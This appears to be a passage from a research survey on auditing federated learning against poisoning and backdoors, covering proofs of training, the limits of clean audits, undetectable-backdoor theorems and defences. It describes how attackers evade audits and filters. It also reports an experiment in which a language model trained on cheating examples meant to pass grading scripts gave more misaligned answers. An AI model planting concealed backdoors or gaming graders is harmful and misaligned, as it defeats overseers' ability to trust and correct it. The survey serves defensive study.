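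Keeping the test examples secret beforehand can't fix this. *FedMark-FM* (2026), a design for a market in which clients earn money for their contributions, requires hidden test inputs because clients could otherwise train their models to do well on them. Hiding the inputs makes sense if the answer depends on how the client trained, but in the gradient challenge the client can calculate the right answer as soon as the examples arrive.

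A client that skips its training can pass the challenge for the same reason. It needs to process only 16 examples to answer, and can then send a made-up update. A client that trains on forbidden data can also pass, because the server supplies the examples.

The challenge still makes some attacks less convenient, because standard attack software alters the model during the training round and has to be adapted to use a second copy. An attacker with only one copy would find it hard to hide. In another experiment, Kuehne-Schlinkert tried to alter the model without changing its gradient on the server's examples. Even when the attack retained only 1.9% of its strength, it changed 74% of the rounded numbers.

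Clients that study the global model without altering it give correct answers even with a single copy. Kuehne-Schlinkert tried to catch them by timing their replies. Comparing each client's times with its own past times caught nobody. Comparing clients with each other worked under steady conditions, but it flagged half the honest clients when simulated network delays varied by 200 milliseconds.

### Attestation and proofs of training

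Kuehne-Schlinkert argues that closing the gap requires evidence of what the client ran, which could come from attestation or a cryptographic proof of training. For attestation, the client would run the training program in a secure enclave, which the computer's owner can't read or alter. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) explains that an enclave can issue a report containing a hash of the program and data about the run. The enclave signs the report with a key that the hardware manufacturer vouches for.

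If the report also contains hashes of the global model and the update, the server can check that the prescribed program computed the update from that model. A client that made up its update, or changed it after training, couldn't produce a valid report.

But this solves less of the problem than Kuehne-Schlinkert suggests. A client could train correctly in the enclave and still attack a copy of the model on another computer. To prevent that, the server would have to encrypt the global model so that only the enclave could read it, but then the client could no longer inspect the model or use it freely. A cryptographic proof wouldn't prevent the attack, because the client needs the model's parameters to compute the proof.

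Another weakness of enclaves is that they lose their memory when they restart. They can store encrypted data on an ordinary disk, but the computer's owner can give them back an old version. Takagi and Hasegawa address this problem for an enclave on the server by having randomly chosen clients check in each round that the enclave has the latest data. The server can't choose accomplices as checkers, and its chance of getting a false version accepted can be as low as 10⁻⁸. The checks add a small, constant amount of work for each client.

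A client's own enclave might need similar protection. Otherwise the client could restart the enclave, train several times on different data, and submit whichever update it preferred.

Proofs of training don't always need special hardware. In Proof-of-Learning, an early version, the trainer saves intermediate models along with the data and settings, and the auditor repeats parts of the training to check whether the results match. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, consider this too resource-intensive for large language models and ineffective against backdoors, which may change the parameters only slightly. In a federation, clients would also have to hand over their data.

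A client can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it performed the prescribed calculation on some set of data without revealing the data. Kuehne-Schlinkert points to TMT-FL, a system that applies such proofs to federated learning, but notes that both the proofs and attestation require more resources than the gradient challenge.

### Repeating part of a training step

Seddik and colleagues propose a cheaper check called Proof-of-Training-Steps. They have in mind a company where a supervisor doesn't fully trust the developer who trains a language model. After each step, the developer hands over the new parameters and a recipe, which lists the batch of examples, the random seed and the other settings. The auditor starts from the same earlier model and repeats the step, but recalculates only the last layer or the last few layers. It then measures

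distance = square root of the sum of (auditor's parameter − developer's parameter)²

over all the parameters it recalculated. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the auditor rejects the step. For example, suppose a parameter stands at 2.0 and the declared batch should change it to 1.7. If the developer reports 1.5, that parameter alone contributes a distance of 0.2.

A single step calculates all its changes from the same starting parameters, so the last layer should come out the same even if the auditor leaves out the earlier layers. This no longer holds after several steps, because the earlier layers have changed and pass different signals to the last one. In the experiments, the check became less sensitive when the auditor covered more than one step at a time.

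The tests used four language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The developer claimed to have trained on a clean batch but had poisoned part of it to plant a backdoor. In three of the models, the distance rose clearly above the honest level when 10% of the batch was poisoned. In Llama-3.2-1B, checking only the last layer revealed the attack at 50% poisoning, although a refusal backdoor already had an average attack success rate of 56% at 10%. Checking a few more layers made attacks on this model easier to detect.

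Checking a training step took as little as a third of the time needed to perform it. Seddik and colleagues report how far the distances rose, but not the true- and false-positive rates at a given threshold.

An auditor could save more time by checking a random sample of steps. If a client cheats in 20 steps and the auditor checks 5% of all steps, the chance of catching at least one instance of cheating is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, assuming the checks make no mistakes. The client would have to submit a record of every step before learning which ones the auditor had chosen. Checks like this could expose a client that skips training, because the declared examples wouldn't lead to the parameters it reports.

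The method doesn't suit most federations in its present form. The auditor needs the same hardware as the trainer, which is unlikely when many organisations take part. LoRA adapters don't normally change the last layer, so the auditor would have nothing to compare there. The auditor also has to see the training examples. An enclave on the client's computer might be able to run the check without revealing them, but Seddik and colleagues did not test this.

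### Correct training on poisoned data

A training check compares the result with the inputs the trainer declares. As Seddik and colleagues acknowledge, their method fails when the trainer truthfully declares a recipe that contains poisoned data. In a company, the supervisor can at least read the declared examples and notice the poisoned ones. In a federation, the examples stay with the client, and a zero-knowledge proof is designed to keep them hidden.

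In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, for example, the attackers who weakened a language model's refusals ran the prescribed training program. With suitable hardware, they could have provided a valid attestation for every update.

A proof could show that a client followed some rules about data, such as using the same records in every round or using none that appeared on a list of deleted records. But it couldn't show that a diagnosis was correct or that a patient had given consent, because the computation contains no independent evidence of either.

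Attesting where the data came from would help in some cases. The phone that Avent and colleagues imagined would certify that pictures came from its own camera, which would stop a client from adding a trigger with editing software. The client could still put a sticker on a real object as the trigger and photograph it.

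## What a clean audit result can and cannot prove

A proof of correct training cannot show that a client's data were harmless, so an auditor still has to test how the models behave. If a test exposes a fault, the auditor can repeat the test and show the result to others. A clean result is harder to interpret, because the model may have no fault or the auditor may not have tried the inputs that would expose one.

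### What 3,000 clean prompts rule out

Suppose a fraction p of the prompts an auditor might draw would expose a fault. Each prompt misses it with probability 1 − p, so n independent prompts all miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model answers 1% of prompts wrongly, 300 prompts will all miss the fault about 5% of the time. If the fault rate is 0.1%, it takes 3,000 prompts to get the risk that low, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. An auditor who sees 3,000 clean answers can therefore exclude, at 95% confidence, only fault rates above about 0.1%. In general, the limit after n clean answers is about 3/n, so excluding a rate of one in a million takes about three million prompts. A model that answers a million prompts a day could pass the 3,000-prompt test and still give almost a thousand faulty answers daily.

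The formula assumes independent prompts. If the 3,000 prompts are 60 requests in 50 wordings each, and the model responds the same way to every wording of a request, the auditor has made only 60 independent draws and the limit is about 5%.

The limit also applies only to prompts drawn the way the auditor drew them. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) simulated a federation in which attackers labeled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as "truck". The clients trained on CIFAR-10, an image collection that contains no Southwest planes, so an auditor could draw any number of test images from it without finding the backdoor.

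A secret trigger makes this worse, because the attacker can choose one that the auditor has almost no chance of hitting at random. If the trigger is one of 119 trillion possible three-token sequences and the auditor adds three random tokens to each of 3,000 prompts, the chance that any prompt contains the trigger is about one in 40 billion.

A directed search, like those in the audits of language models, may find a fault much sooner than random prompts. But if the search finds nothing, the auditor can't calculate an upper limit on the fault rate, because the prompts aren't a random sample. And if a client runs the prompts itself, it can answer them with a clean copy of the model instead of the one being audited.

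### How far a clean result clears a client

When attackers are rare, most of the clients that an audit flags may be honest. If 10 of 1,000 clients are malicious, an audit with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% flags about 59 clients on average, of whom only about 9 are malicious.

The same audit is more informative about the clients it clears. It passes one malicious client and about 940 honest ones, so a clean result reduces the chance that a client is malicious from 1% to about 0.1%. But this depends on the true-positive rate staying high. If the attackers know the audit and adapt until it flags only 5% of them, then on average 9.5 of the 950 clients it passes are malicious. The chance that a cleared client is malicious is then 1%, the same as before the audit.

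Repeating the audit helps if its mistakes are independent. If the auditor accuses only clients that fail twice, it catches 8.1 malicious clients and wrongly accuses about 2.5 honest ones on average, so roughly three quarters of the accused are guilty. But honest clients with unusual data tend to fail every time. Wang and colleagues gave correctly labelled images of another airline's planes to one honest client. Krum rejected that client as too different, and the global model did poorly on those planes.

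### Backdoors that no audit can find

If an audit flags backdoored and clean models equally often, its result is no evidence of whether a model has a backdoor. Cryptographers call a backdoor undetectable if every test that runs in feasible time flags backdoored and clean models at rates that differ only negligibly. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that such backdoors exist if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

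The attacker is a company that trains a whole model for a customer, such as a classifier that decides on a bank's loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application so that the classifier approves it, perhaps by changing only the last few digits of the requested amount.

If the customer can only submit inputs and read the outputs, the company can plant an undetectable backdoor in any classifier. This theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Even a customer who has all the parameters, and might notice something odd in them, can't feasibly find a single input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. Draguns and colleagues (2024) claim that language models can also have backdoors that an auditor with full access to the parameters can't elicit without the trigger.

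Hiding a backdoor from someone who inspects the parameters is harder, and the 2022 theorems cover only two kinds of network, both with a single hidden layer of random features. The proof for one kind assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The proof for the other assumes the same about sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a faint pattern that involves only a few of many noisy measurements. In both cases, the backdoor stays hidden even if the customer sees the training data.

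Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended the second kind of guarantee to pre-trained image classifiers, for an attacker who sets the final parameters. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that some backdoors remain hidden even from an auditor with unlimited computing power. Their measure is the total variation distance between backdoored and clean models, which is the most by which any test's true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate. If the distance is 1%, a test that flags 5% of clean models can flag at most 6% of backdoored ones. The distance shrinks roughly in proportion to

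√(m/n)

where the network's first layer condenses n input numbers into m.

This theorem covers deep networks, but only if the first layer is random and stays fixed during training, and the later layers neither greatly amplify nor greatly shrink differences between their inputs. The backdoor lets its owner find pairs of different inputs for which the model gives almost the same output. Clean models of this type also have such pairs, but nobody can feasibly find them. The backdoored model therefore differs mainly in that its trainer knows a secret about it, and an auditor can't tell that from the parameters.

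An undetectable backdoor isn't necessarily useful. Bogdanov and colleagues note that in the lattice-based construction from 2022, someone without the key can find altered inputs that work at least as well as the owner's.

Two further results don't depend on cryptography. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that no detector can work against every attacker without some assumption about what the attacker does, except when the data can take very few values. Wang and colleagues showed that deciding whether a network gives the right answer to every input is NP-hard, even for an auditor who knows all the right answers. This means that no fast method is likely to work on every network, but one may still work on most of the networks that auditors meet.

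The theorems rule out a general audit that certifies a model as free of every possible backdoor. They don't contradict the successful tests on ordinary backdoors, which attackers planted without cryptography.

### Defences that don't need to find the backdoor

An auditor who can't certify a model may still be able to check each input when someone uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses this as a game. The attacker picks a model, and an input is then drawn at random as the trigger. The attacker alters the model to change its answer to the trigger, but may change its answers to at most a small share ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the original model with a random input or the altered model with the trigger, and has to work out which.

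The rarity of the trigger helps the defender here. Suppose ε is 0.1%, and the defender collects the suspect model's answers to 200 random inputs. The chance that the backdoor altered none of these answers is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%, so a new model trained on them probably has no backdoor. If the new model disagrees with the suspect model about the input in question, that input may be the trigger. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

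This works only if a small sample is enough to learn from. The relevant measure is the VC dimension d of a class of models, the largest number of inputs to which the class can give every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. For straight lines that divide points on a plane, d is 3. Christiano and colleagues proved that the best possible defence fails with a probability roughly proportional to

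d × ε

until it does no better than guessing. A flexible class of models therefore needs a much rarer trigger before the defence is reliable. Their general method also takes exponential time, which makes it useless for large models.

Faster defences exist for some classes. If a feasible algorithm can learn a class from examples, a feasible algorithm can also defend it. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, are particularly easy to defend when all inputs are equally likely. The defender only has to check whether the input led to an unusually long series of questions. But no feasible defence works for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits, assuming that one-way functions and a strong way of scrambling programs exist.

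The assumption that the trigger is random favors the defender. A real attacker would choose the trigger, and if the game allowed this, the attacker could make the altered model indistinguishable from the original.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) lets the attacker choose the input but assumes that the task has a simple structure. Its method removes a backdoor's effect without looking for the backdoor.

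For example, suppose a model should multiply by 3, with all arithmetic wrapping around at 100. It is correct except for a backdoor at 7, where it gives 50 instead of 21. To get the answer for 7, the defender picks a random number, say 40, and queries the model on 47 and 40. The model returns 41 and 20, and the difference is 21, the correct answer. Only two of the 100 possible random numbers, 0 and 7, would make the defender query the backdoor. Repeating the procedure and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

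The defender doesn't need to see the model's parameters, so it doesn't matter how well the attacker hid the backdoor in them. But this defense relies on a known relationship between the answers to different inputs. The proofs cover tasks where the right answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, and a class of yes-or-no tasks that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody has shown that writing text or diagnosing X-rays has a structure this simple.

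The closest equivalent in federated learning combines filtering with retraining. Fenaux and colleagues compare attacks by δ, the distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one. Filters catch attacks with a large δ, and briefly retraining the averaged model on clean data removes those with a small δ. For example, if a filter catches every attack with δ above 5 and retraining removes every attack with δ below 3, an attacker can aim for 4. A better filter or stronger retraining could close this gap.

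In experiments by Fenaux and colleagues with 20 clients, attackers who targeted the gaps defeated 13 existing defences, using at most four malicious clients and sometimes only one. Three combinations of filtering and retraining withstood every attack, even though the attackers knew the defence and saw all the honest updates before sending their own. These combinations required the server to have a few thousand clean examples. This is strong experimental evidence, but Fenaux and colleagues only conjecture that the gap can disappear completely. The filters also require access to individual updates, so the full defence doesn't work under secure aggregation.

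### From a whole model to one client's update

In the undetectability theorems, the attacker supplies the whole model, so none of them covers a client that supplies one update for the server to average with others.

Late in training, a client can use model replacement to come close to supplying the whole model, although Wang and colleagues note that the client must know details such as the total amount of data in the round. If the server doesn't cap the size of updates, a client could in principle install a model it had prepared in advance with an undetectable backdoor.

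The honest clients would then continue training that model. The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues leaves open whether the backdoors hidden in the parameters would survive this training. It proves that an attacker can rebuild any network so that further training by gradient descent never changes it. But the rebuilt network has an extra layer, and a client can't add a layer to the global model. The honest clients would probably also notice that their training no longer had any effect.

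In the theorems about random features, the attacker follows the training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers that set the network's first layer. A client in a federation doesn't normally control those numbers, because the server sets the starting parameters, and a language model usually comes from an outside developer. The theorems therefore apply more naturally to a dishonest server or developer than to a client. Even a federation that audits every client perfectly could start from a model with an undetectable backdoor.

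Clients that only poison their data have even less control over the parameters. Goldwasser and colleagues expect such attacks to be detectable in principle, because statistical methods have found traces of poisoned examples in a model's internal signals. But an auditor in a federation may be unable to use those methods, since they generally compare the signals for poisoned and clean training examples, which the clients do not share.

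The auditor also has the global model from before the update, which the theorems don't account for. A change that looks harmless in a finished model may look strange next to the earlier version. Averaging might also disturb the precise pattern on which a hidden backdoor depends. So it remains unknown whether an ordinary client can plant a backdoor that is undetectable in the cryptographic sense. This is little reassurance to an auditor, because a backdoor only has to escape the tests the auditor runs.

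### Harm that appears only in combination

Even a perfect test of each client's update wouldn't guarantee a safe average. A neural network multiplies many of its parameters together, so two changes can together have an effect that neither has alone. Suppose two parameters, u and v, both start at 0, and the model misbehaves once u × v reaches 1. One client's update raises u by 2 and another's raises v by 2. If the auditor adds only one of these updates to the global model, the product is still 0 and the model passes. The average of the two updates raises both parameters by 1, so the product is 1 and the model misbehaves.

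In a distributed backdoor, several attackers each train on one piece of a trigger, such as one of four short bars, and the global model is meant to respond when all the pieces appear together. Earlier papers reported that this was stronger and stealthier than a single attacker using the complete trigger. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of distributed and coordinated backdoors and found that none had made the comparison needed to test this claim, between a split trigger and a complete one with the same number of attackers.

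In 875 simulated training runs on image classifiers, adding attackers raised the attack success rate by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points, depending on the setting. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions were tuned equally well. The reported advantage came mainly from having more attackers.

The pieces also worked individually. In models trained on a split trigger, the best single piece typically worked 86% as often as the complete trigger, compared with 19% in models trained on the complete trigger. No model needed all the pieces. Splitting the trigger didn't help the malicious updates get past filters either. On CIFAR-10, a filter called FLTrust accepted 58% of the updates with split triggers and 64% of those with complete ones.

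Splitting the trigger into pieces made some backdoors harder to repair. When the pieces were in the four corners of the image, the attack still succeeded 58% of the time after a repair based on Neural Cleanse, compared with 35% for a complete trigger in the same layout. An auditor should therefore test single pieces and different layouts as well as the full trigger. These results cover only visible patches in images.

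Other attackers coordinate their updates directly. They shrink or rotate each update to make it look less suspicious but preserve the sum of the malicious updates, which defeats filters that examine updates one at a time. Tests of the combined model should be less vulnerable, but according to Lian and colleagues, researchers have hardly tried them against this kind of attack.

Research on training data gives better evidence that harmless-looking contributions can be harmful together. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed that clean data can activate a backdoor that poisoned data alone fails to create. They trained each model in one place on a single dataset, not through federated learning.

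In one experiment, researchers told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting lists contained no German words, and a copy of the original model trained on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists for other users, which the model had written without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never did so for other names. Training for longer on Michael's lists alone did not have this effect.

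Clarke and colleagues suggest that this happens because the poisoned lists always combine the name with the same task. The model can't tell which of them goes with German, and it tends to link German with the task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without the name or the hidden tendency towards German, so the model links German with the name instead. Their simplified formula for the strength of the backdoor is

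L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here nₚ is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q is how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the strength for 5,000 poisoned examples is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples.

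They found the same pattern with a more harmful behaviour. They trained a model on examples of cheating on tasks, with an instruction to do whatever passes the grading script. When given that instruction with unrelated questions, the model gave misaligned answers, such as harmful ones, 6.7% of the time, close to the untrained model's 4.3%. When 80% of the training examples were honest answers under an ordinary instruction, the rate rose to 15.7%. When the clean examples were mathematics problems instead, the rate was only 6.0%, so the clean examples had to resemble the cheating ones to raise it.

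Whether honest clients' updates can activate another client's poison is still untested. Clients in a federation often train on the same kind of task, so honest clients could unknowingly supply suitable clean data. An auditor who tested the malicious client's update alone might then find nothing, because that client had trained only on the poisoned part. But averaging updates matches training on the combined data only when each client takes a single step of plain gradient descent and the updates are suitably weighted, and clients usually take many steps. The German backdoor also failed to appear in one of the two language models when Clarke and colleagues trained its adapter with plain gradient descent instead of AdamW, a method that adjusts the step size for each parameter.

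## How test conditions differ from working federations

Most of the experiments described so far simulated 5 to 100 clients, and attackers often made up 10% to 30% of them. Working federations range from two banks to millions of phones. They also differ in what an auditor can inspect and in what happens to a client that fails an audit.

### Phones that train a keyboard

Google trains language models for Gboard, its Android keyboard, on what people type. Daly and colleagues, who work at Google, describe an older and a newer training system. In the older one, phones computed updates and sent them under secure aggregation. Training one Japanese model took 3,000 rounds over 38 days, during which 35.5 million phones were available at some point and 8.5 million contributed. Google could examine only the global model and the sums of updates. Phone owners could, with substantial effort, inspect the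 program on their own phones, but they couldn't check what the server did.

In the newer system, phones upload encrypted training data, and secure enclaves on Google's servers train the model. A key service, which also runs in enclaves, releases the decryption keys only to programs that Google listed in a public log before the upload. Outside auditors can therefore read the training program without owning a phone, but neither they nor Google can read the uploads. Google already uses this system for Gboard. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) reports a related system in production for studying how people use generative AI.

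This design protects privacy and also changes what an attacker can do. Phones no longer compute updates, so a malicious phone can't manipulate one and can only upload false text. The system accepts any Python program, so Google could in principle test the uploads for poisoning inside the enclaves. Attackers could read the test if it were published, although the system also lets an operator keep the processing of each user's data private. Both generations use differential privacy, which limits each phone's influence and adds random noise so that the model depends very little on any one person. That should also weaken a lone attacker. However, the system doesn't aim to find and expel malicious phones, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current enclaves have known security weaknesses.

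### Hospitals and banks

A federation of organisations has stronger sanctions against manipulation. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) notes that contracts bind the members and that professionals maintain their software. A member that manipulates its updates risks a claim for breach of contract, and an outsider who breaks into a bank's systems to do so risks prosecution. The paper concludes that manipulated updates are not a practical threat in such federations, but it did not test this argument about incentives.

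They consider it more likely that a bank's customers or a hospital's patients supply false data. The organisation can then audit first by inspecting its own records, which nobody can do for a phone. The training coordinator can examine each member's updates, unless secure aggregation hides them, and can demand evidence of what ran on a member's computers. Daly and colleagues mention OpenFL, Intel software that can run clients' training in enclaves so that the server can check the program before accepting an update.

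### Open training over the internet

Some recent projects train language models on computers that strangers contribute. The training data are usually public, so these projects aren't federated learning in the usual sense, but they have the same problem with untrusted participants. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that anyone with at least eight high-end GPUs could help to train. According to *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), the run combined the work of at most 20 participants at a time.

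A program called the validator audits each client's update by measuring the model's loss on small batches of text before and after applying it, and scores the client by the improvement. Each client has its own assigned text. If its update improves the model more on random text than on the assigned text, the client gets a negative score, because it may have copied someone else's work. The validator leaves low-scoring clients out of the average, which presumably also reduces their reward. To save time, it runs the loss test on only some clients in each round.

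Clients put their updates in online storage that all the others can read, so any participant could examine them. The loss test should expose clients that skip the work or damage the model. But a backdoor that doesn't affect the model's performance on ordinary text might not lower a client's score.

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, divided a model among the participants, so contributors, unlike clients in ordinary federated learning, couldn't query the whole model. Their company, Pluralis, trained the 8.6-billion-parameter Pluralis-8B over 40 days using 330 contributed computers, each holding only one of the model's seven consecutive parts. Pluralis ran the first and last parts itself, checked contributors' software before admitting them, and did all the averaging on its own machines. A computer with serious faults shut itself down but could apply to rejoin.

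Splitting the model allows a different kind of attack, because each computer passes its results directly into the next part. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), also from Pluralis, places trusted checkers between the parts. These compare each computer's signals with a running average of earlier ones and ban computers that repeatedly fail the check. In tests with up to 176 computers, the checkers usually caught attacks that did serious damage but could miss weaker ones. The tests covered attempts to disrupt training, not attempts to plant a backdoor. The method also needs an initial period in which every participant is honest, which is hard to ensure when anyone can join.

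### How far the experiments are from these systems

The table compares these systems with a typical image experiment from BackFed, a benchmark by Dao and colleagues that tests many attacks and defences under the same conditions.

| | BackFed image test | Gboard, older system | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | 100 | 8.5 million in one run | Anyone with the hardware | 330 |
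| Clients per round | 10 | 6,500 | At most 20 | All that are active |
| One client's participation | About 30 of 300 rounds | At most 8 of 5,000 rounds in one run | Whenever selected | While connected |
| Share of attackers | 10% | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Data | Photographs, divided unevenly by class | What people type | Public text, assigned to clients | Public text |
| Parameters | Under 20 million | Millions | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
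| Who sees single updates | The server | Nobody | Every participant | The operator |

Audits that collect evidence over many rounds are much better suited to a client that appears 30 times than to one that appears at most eight times. In a comparable run of the newer Gboard system, no client appeared more than three times. The number of updates is also a problem, because one machine running the faster TrojAI scanner would need more than 22 days to search 6,500 updates for backdoors, while a round of the Japanese model took about 18 minutes on average.

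Open internet training is closer to the experiments in the number of clients, but its models are far larger. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) studied attacks on language models that learn from each other's answers. Most of their tests used four models with about 1.5 billion parameters each, one of them malicious. They argue that only the share of malicious answers matters, not the number of participants. That may be true of the attack, but an auditor has more participants to check in a larger network.

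### The case that attacks are weak in practice

Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in 2021 that research on poisoning had greatly overstated the danger. The studies they reviewed typically simulated 50 to 100 clients, with 20% to 50% of them malicious. To control 25% of the clients of an app with a billion installations, an attacker would need 250 million phones.

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% of clients a realistic upper limit for attackers who only corrupt data, and 0.01% for attackers who manipulate updates, because the latter have to break into the phone's software. In a federation of a billion phones, 0.01% is 100,000 phones. Buying that many would cost $2.5 million at their estimate of about $25 for a cheap phone. They note that someone with such resources could make more money from bank fraud or ransomware.

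The experiments tested attacks that make a model worse at everything, on simulated federations of 1,000 to 34,000 clients. The server picked 25 to 50 clients per round. On CIFAR-10, with plain averaging and no defence, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% when 0.1% of clients corrupted their data, and to 82.9% when 0.01% manipulated their updates. On a set of shopping records, manipulated updates reduced accuracy further, from 85.4% to 76.4%. But a simple cap on the size of updates kept the loss below one percentage point at these shares of attackers, about as well as defences that need more computation. Limiting how much data each client may use also helped against corrupted data.

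The result for plain averaging depends heavily on the server picking few clients per round. If 0.01% of clients are malicious and the server picks 50, only about one round in 200 includes an attacker. If it picks 6,500, as Google did, nearly half of rounds include one, and a single huge update is enough to ruin the model if updates aren't capped. Shejwalkar and colleagues also scored each model by its best accuracy in any round, which may have come before the first malicious update. The result for capped updates is more reliable. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients manipulating their updates, the cap kept the loss of accuracy below 5%.

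The study's conclusion doesn't extend to backdoors, which it didn't test. A backdoor changes much less of the model's behaviour than the attacks it tested, so it may need far fewer attackers. The study also assumed that operators already prevent one attacker from running many fake accounts.

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone poisoning a working federation. Han, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Kick Bad Guys Out!*, describe attacks on real systems as infrequent and argue that a defence should therefore not alter training until it finds signs of an attack. But the lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety. An operator whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that it would have reached 85% without an attack, as Shejwalkar and colleagues point out. An operator that sees only sums of updates may also be unable to confirm a suspected attack.

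### What common tests found

Researchers often test their own attack or defence under conditions that favour it. Dao and colleagues found that studies differed in the number of attackers, how often those attackers took part, and how unevenly the data were spread. They also found errors in some published code. The code for one attack, A3FL, allowed pixel values outside the possible range, and the attack became much weaker when they fixed this.

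In Dao and colleagues' main tests, a tenth of the clients were malicious and the server picked clients at random. This greatly weakened the distributed backdoor, which splits the trigger among the attackers. On handwritten characters, its attack success rate was 0.2% even without a defence, compared with 65.2% for a single fixed trigger. The original study assumed that all the attackers took part in the same rounds. When Dao and colleagues restored that condition, the attack became stronger again.

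But several defences did worse than their reputations suggest. The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack. In the middle column, the attackers took part in only one round and scaled up their updates. The last column is for IBA, an attack that adapts its trigger to the current model.

| Defence | Fixed trigger, repeated attack | Fixed trigger, one scaled attack | IBA, repeated attack |
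|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Cap on update size | 48.9% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% | 100% |
| RobustLR | 11.3% | 0.0% | 60.8% |

A defence that stops one kind of attack can fail completely against another. The cap on update size stopped the scaled attack but did little against attackers who sent normal-sized updates in many rounds. Krum had the opposite weakness, because the scaled malicious updates resembled each other and it treated them as typical. RobustLR, which reverses changes that too few clients support, had the best results overall, but the fixed trigger still reached 100% success at some point during the run.

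Defences that try to identify malicious clients did no better against IBA. The most accurate of them, a version of Multi-Krum, caught over 80% of malicious updates in every test, yet IBA still succeeded every time. Dao and colleagues had given this defence the number of malicious updates in each round. Han and colleagues criticise other defences for assuming that this number is known, because attackers don't disclose their presence.

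IBA's results partly overstate the effect of poisoning. Its trigger already worked on up to 60% of CIFAR-10 test images before the attackers sent any poisoned updates, because it exploited weaknesses in the clean model, much like the natural triggers in the TrojAI contest. Removing every malicious client wouldn't fix those weaknesses.

### What stronger attackers found

BackFed's attackers don't know which defence the server uses. The attackers simulated by Fenaux and colleagues do, and they also see all the honest updates. A real client is unlikely to know that much, and under secure aggregation even the server doesn't see individual updates. Fenaux and colleagues justify assuming such strong attackers by analogy with cryptography, where a method that withstands the strongest attacker also withstands weaker ones.

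The researchers ran their attacks on only seven of the 13 existing defences they studied, and expect the other six to fail for similar reasons. On CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, one malicious client defeated a cap on update size with an attack success rate of 90%, and defeated Krum with a rate of 97%. FLAME, a clustering defence, failed against two malicious clients, and a defence called Multi-Metrics failed against four.

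Against eight malicious clients, the three successful combinations of filtering and retraining still left attack success rates of 14%, 27% and 36%. The rates were similar when clients had non-IID data. Fenaux and colleagues count a defence as successful if it keeps the attack success rate below 50%, but a hospital would be unlikely to accept a backdoor that works on a third of triggered scans. The combinations also reduced accuracy to between 75% and 80%, from 85% for an undefended model under the same attack. Combining retraining with a cap on update size was less effective and failed against four malicious clients.

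These results are consistent with those of Shejwalkar and colleagues. A cap on update size may be enough when one phone in 10,000 is malicious and the attacker wants to make the model worse at everything, but it isn't enough when one of 20 hospitals wants to plant a backdoor and knows how the cap works. Much of the evidence for audits falls between these cases, because the attackers had prepared for a different defence, as in Pan and Tang's tests of secret probes.

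### Why audit results expire

An audit tests a model at one moment, but a federation usually keeps training the model afterward. A single scaled attack can plant a backdoor, so a model that passes in round 2,000 can have one in round 2,001.

A model that fails an audit can also pass a later one, because a backdoor can fade once the attackers stop. Dao and colleagues continued training for about 300 rounds after the attackers had stopped. With plain averaging, the fixed trigger still worked more than half the time for 263 rounds on CIFAR-10, but for only 48 on handwritten characters. A late audit may therefore find nothing, even though the model misbehaved while people were using it.

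Audit results about clients go out of date as the membership changes. During the Pluralis-8B run, Avraham and colleagues counted 669 arrivals and 607 departures, including computers that left and came back. With about 17 arrivals a day, a list of cleared participants would soon have been incomplete. Each newcomer in that run went through 500 training steps before its parameters counted in the averages. This delay was meant to bring the newcomer's outdated copy of the model up to date, but a similar delay could give an auditor time to test new clients.

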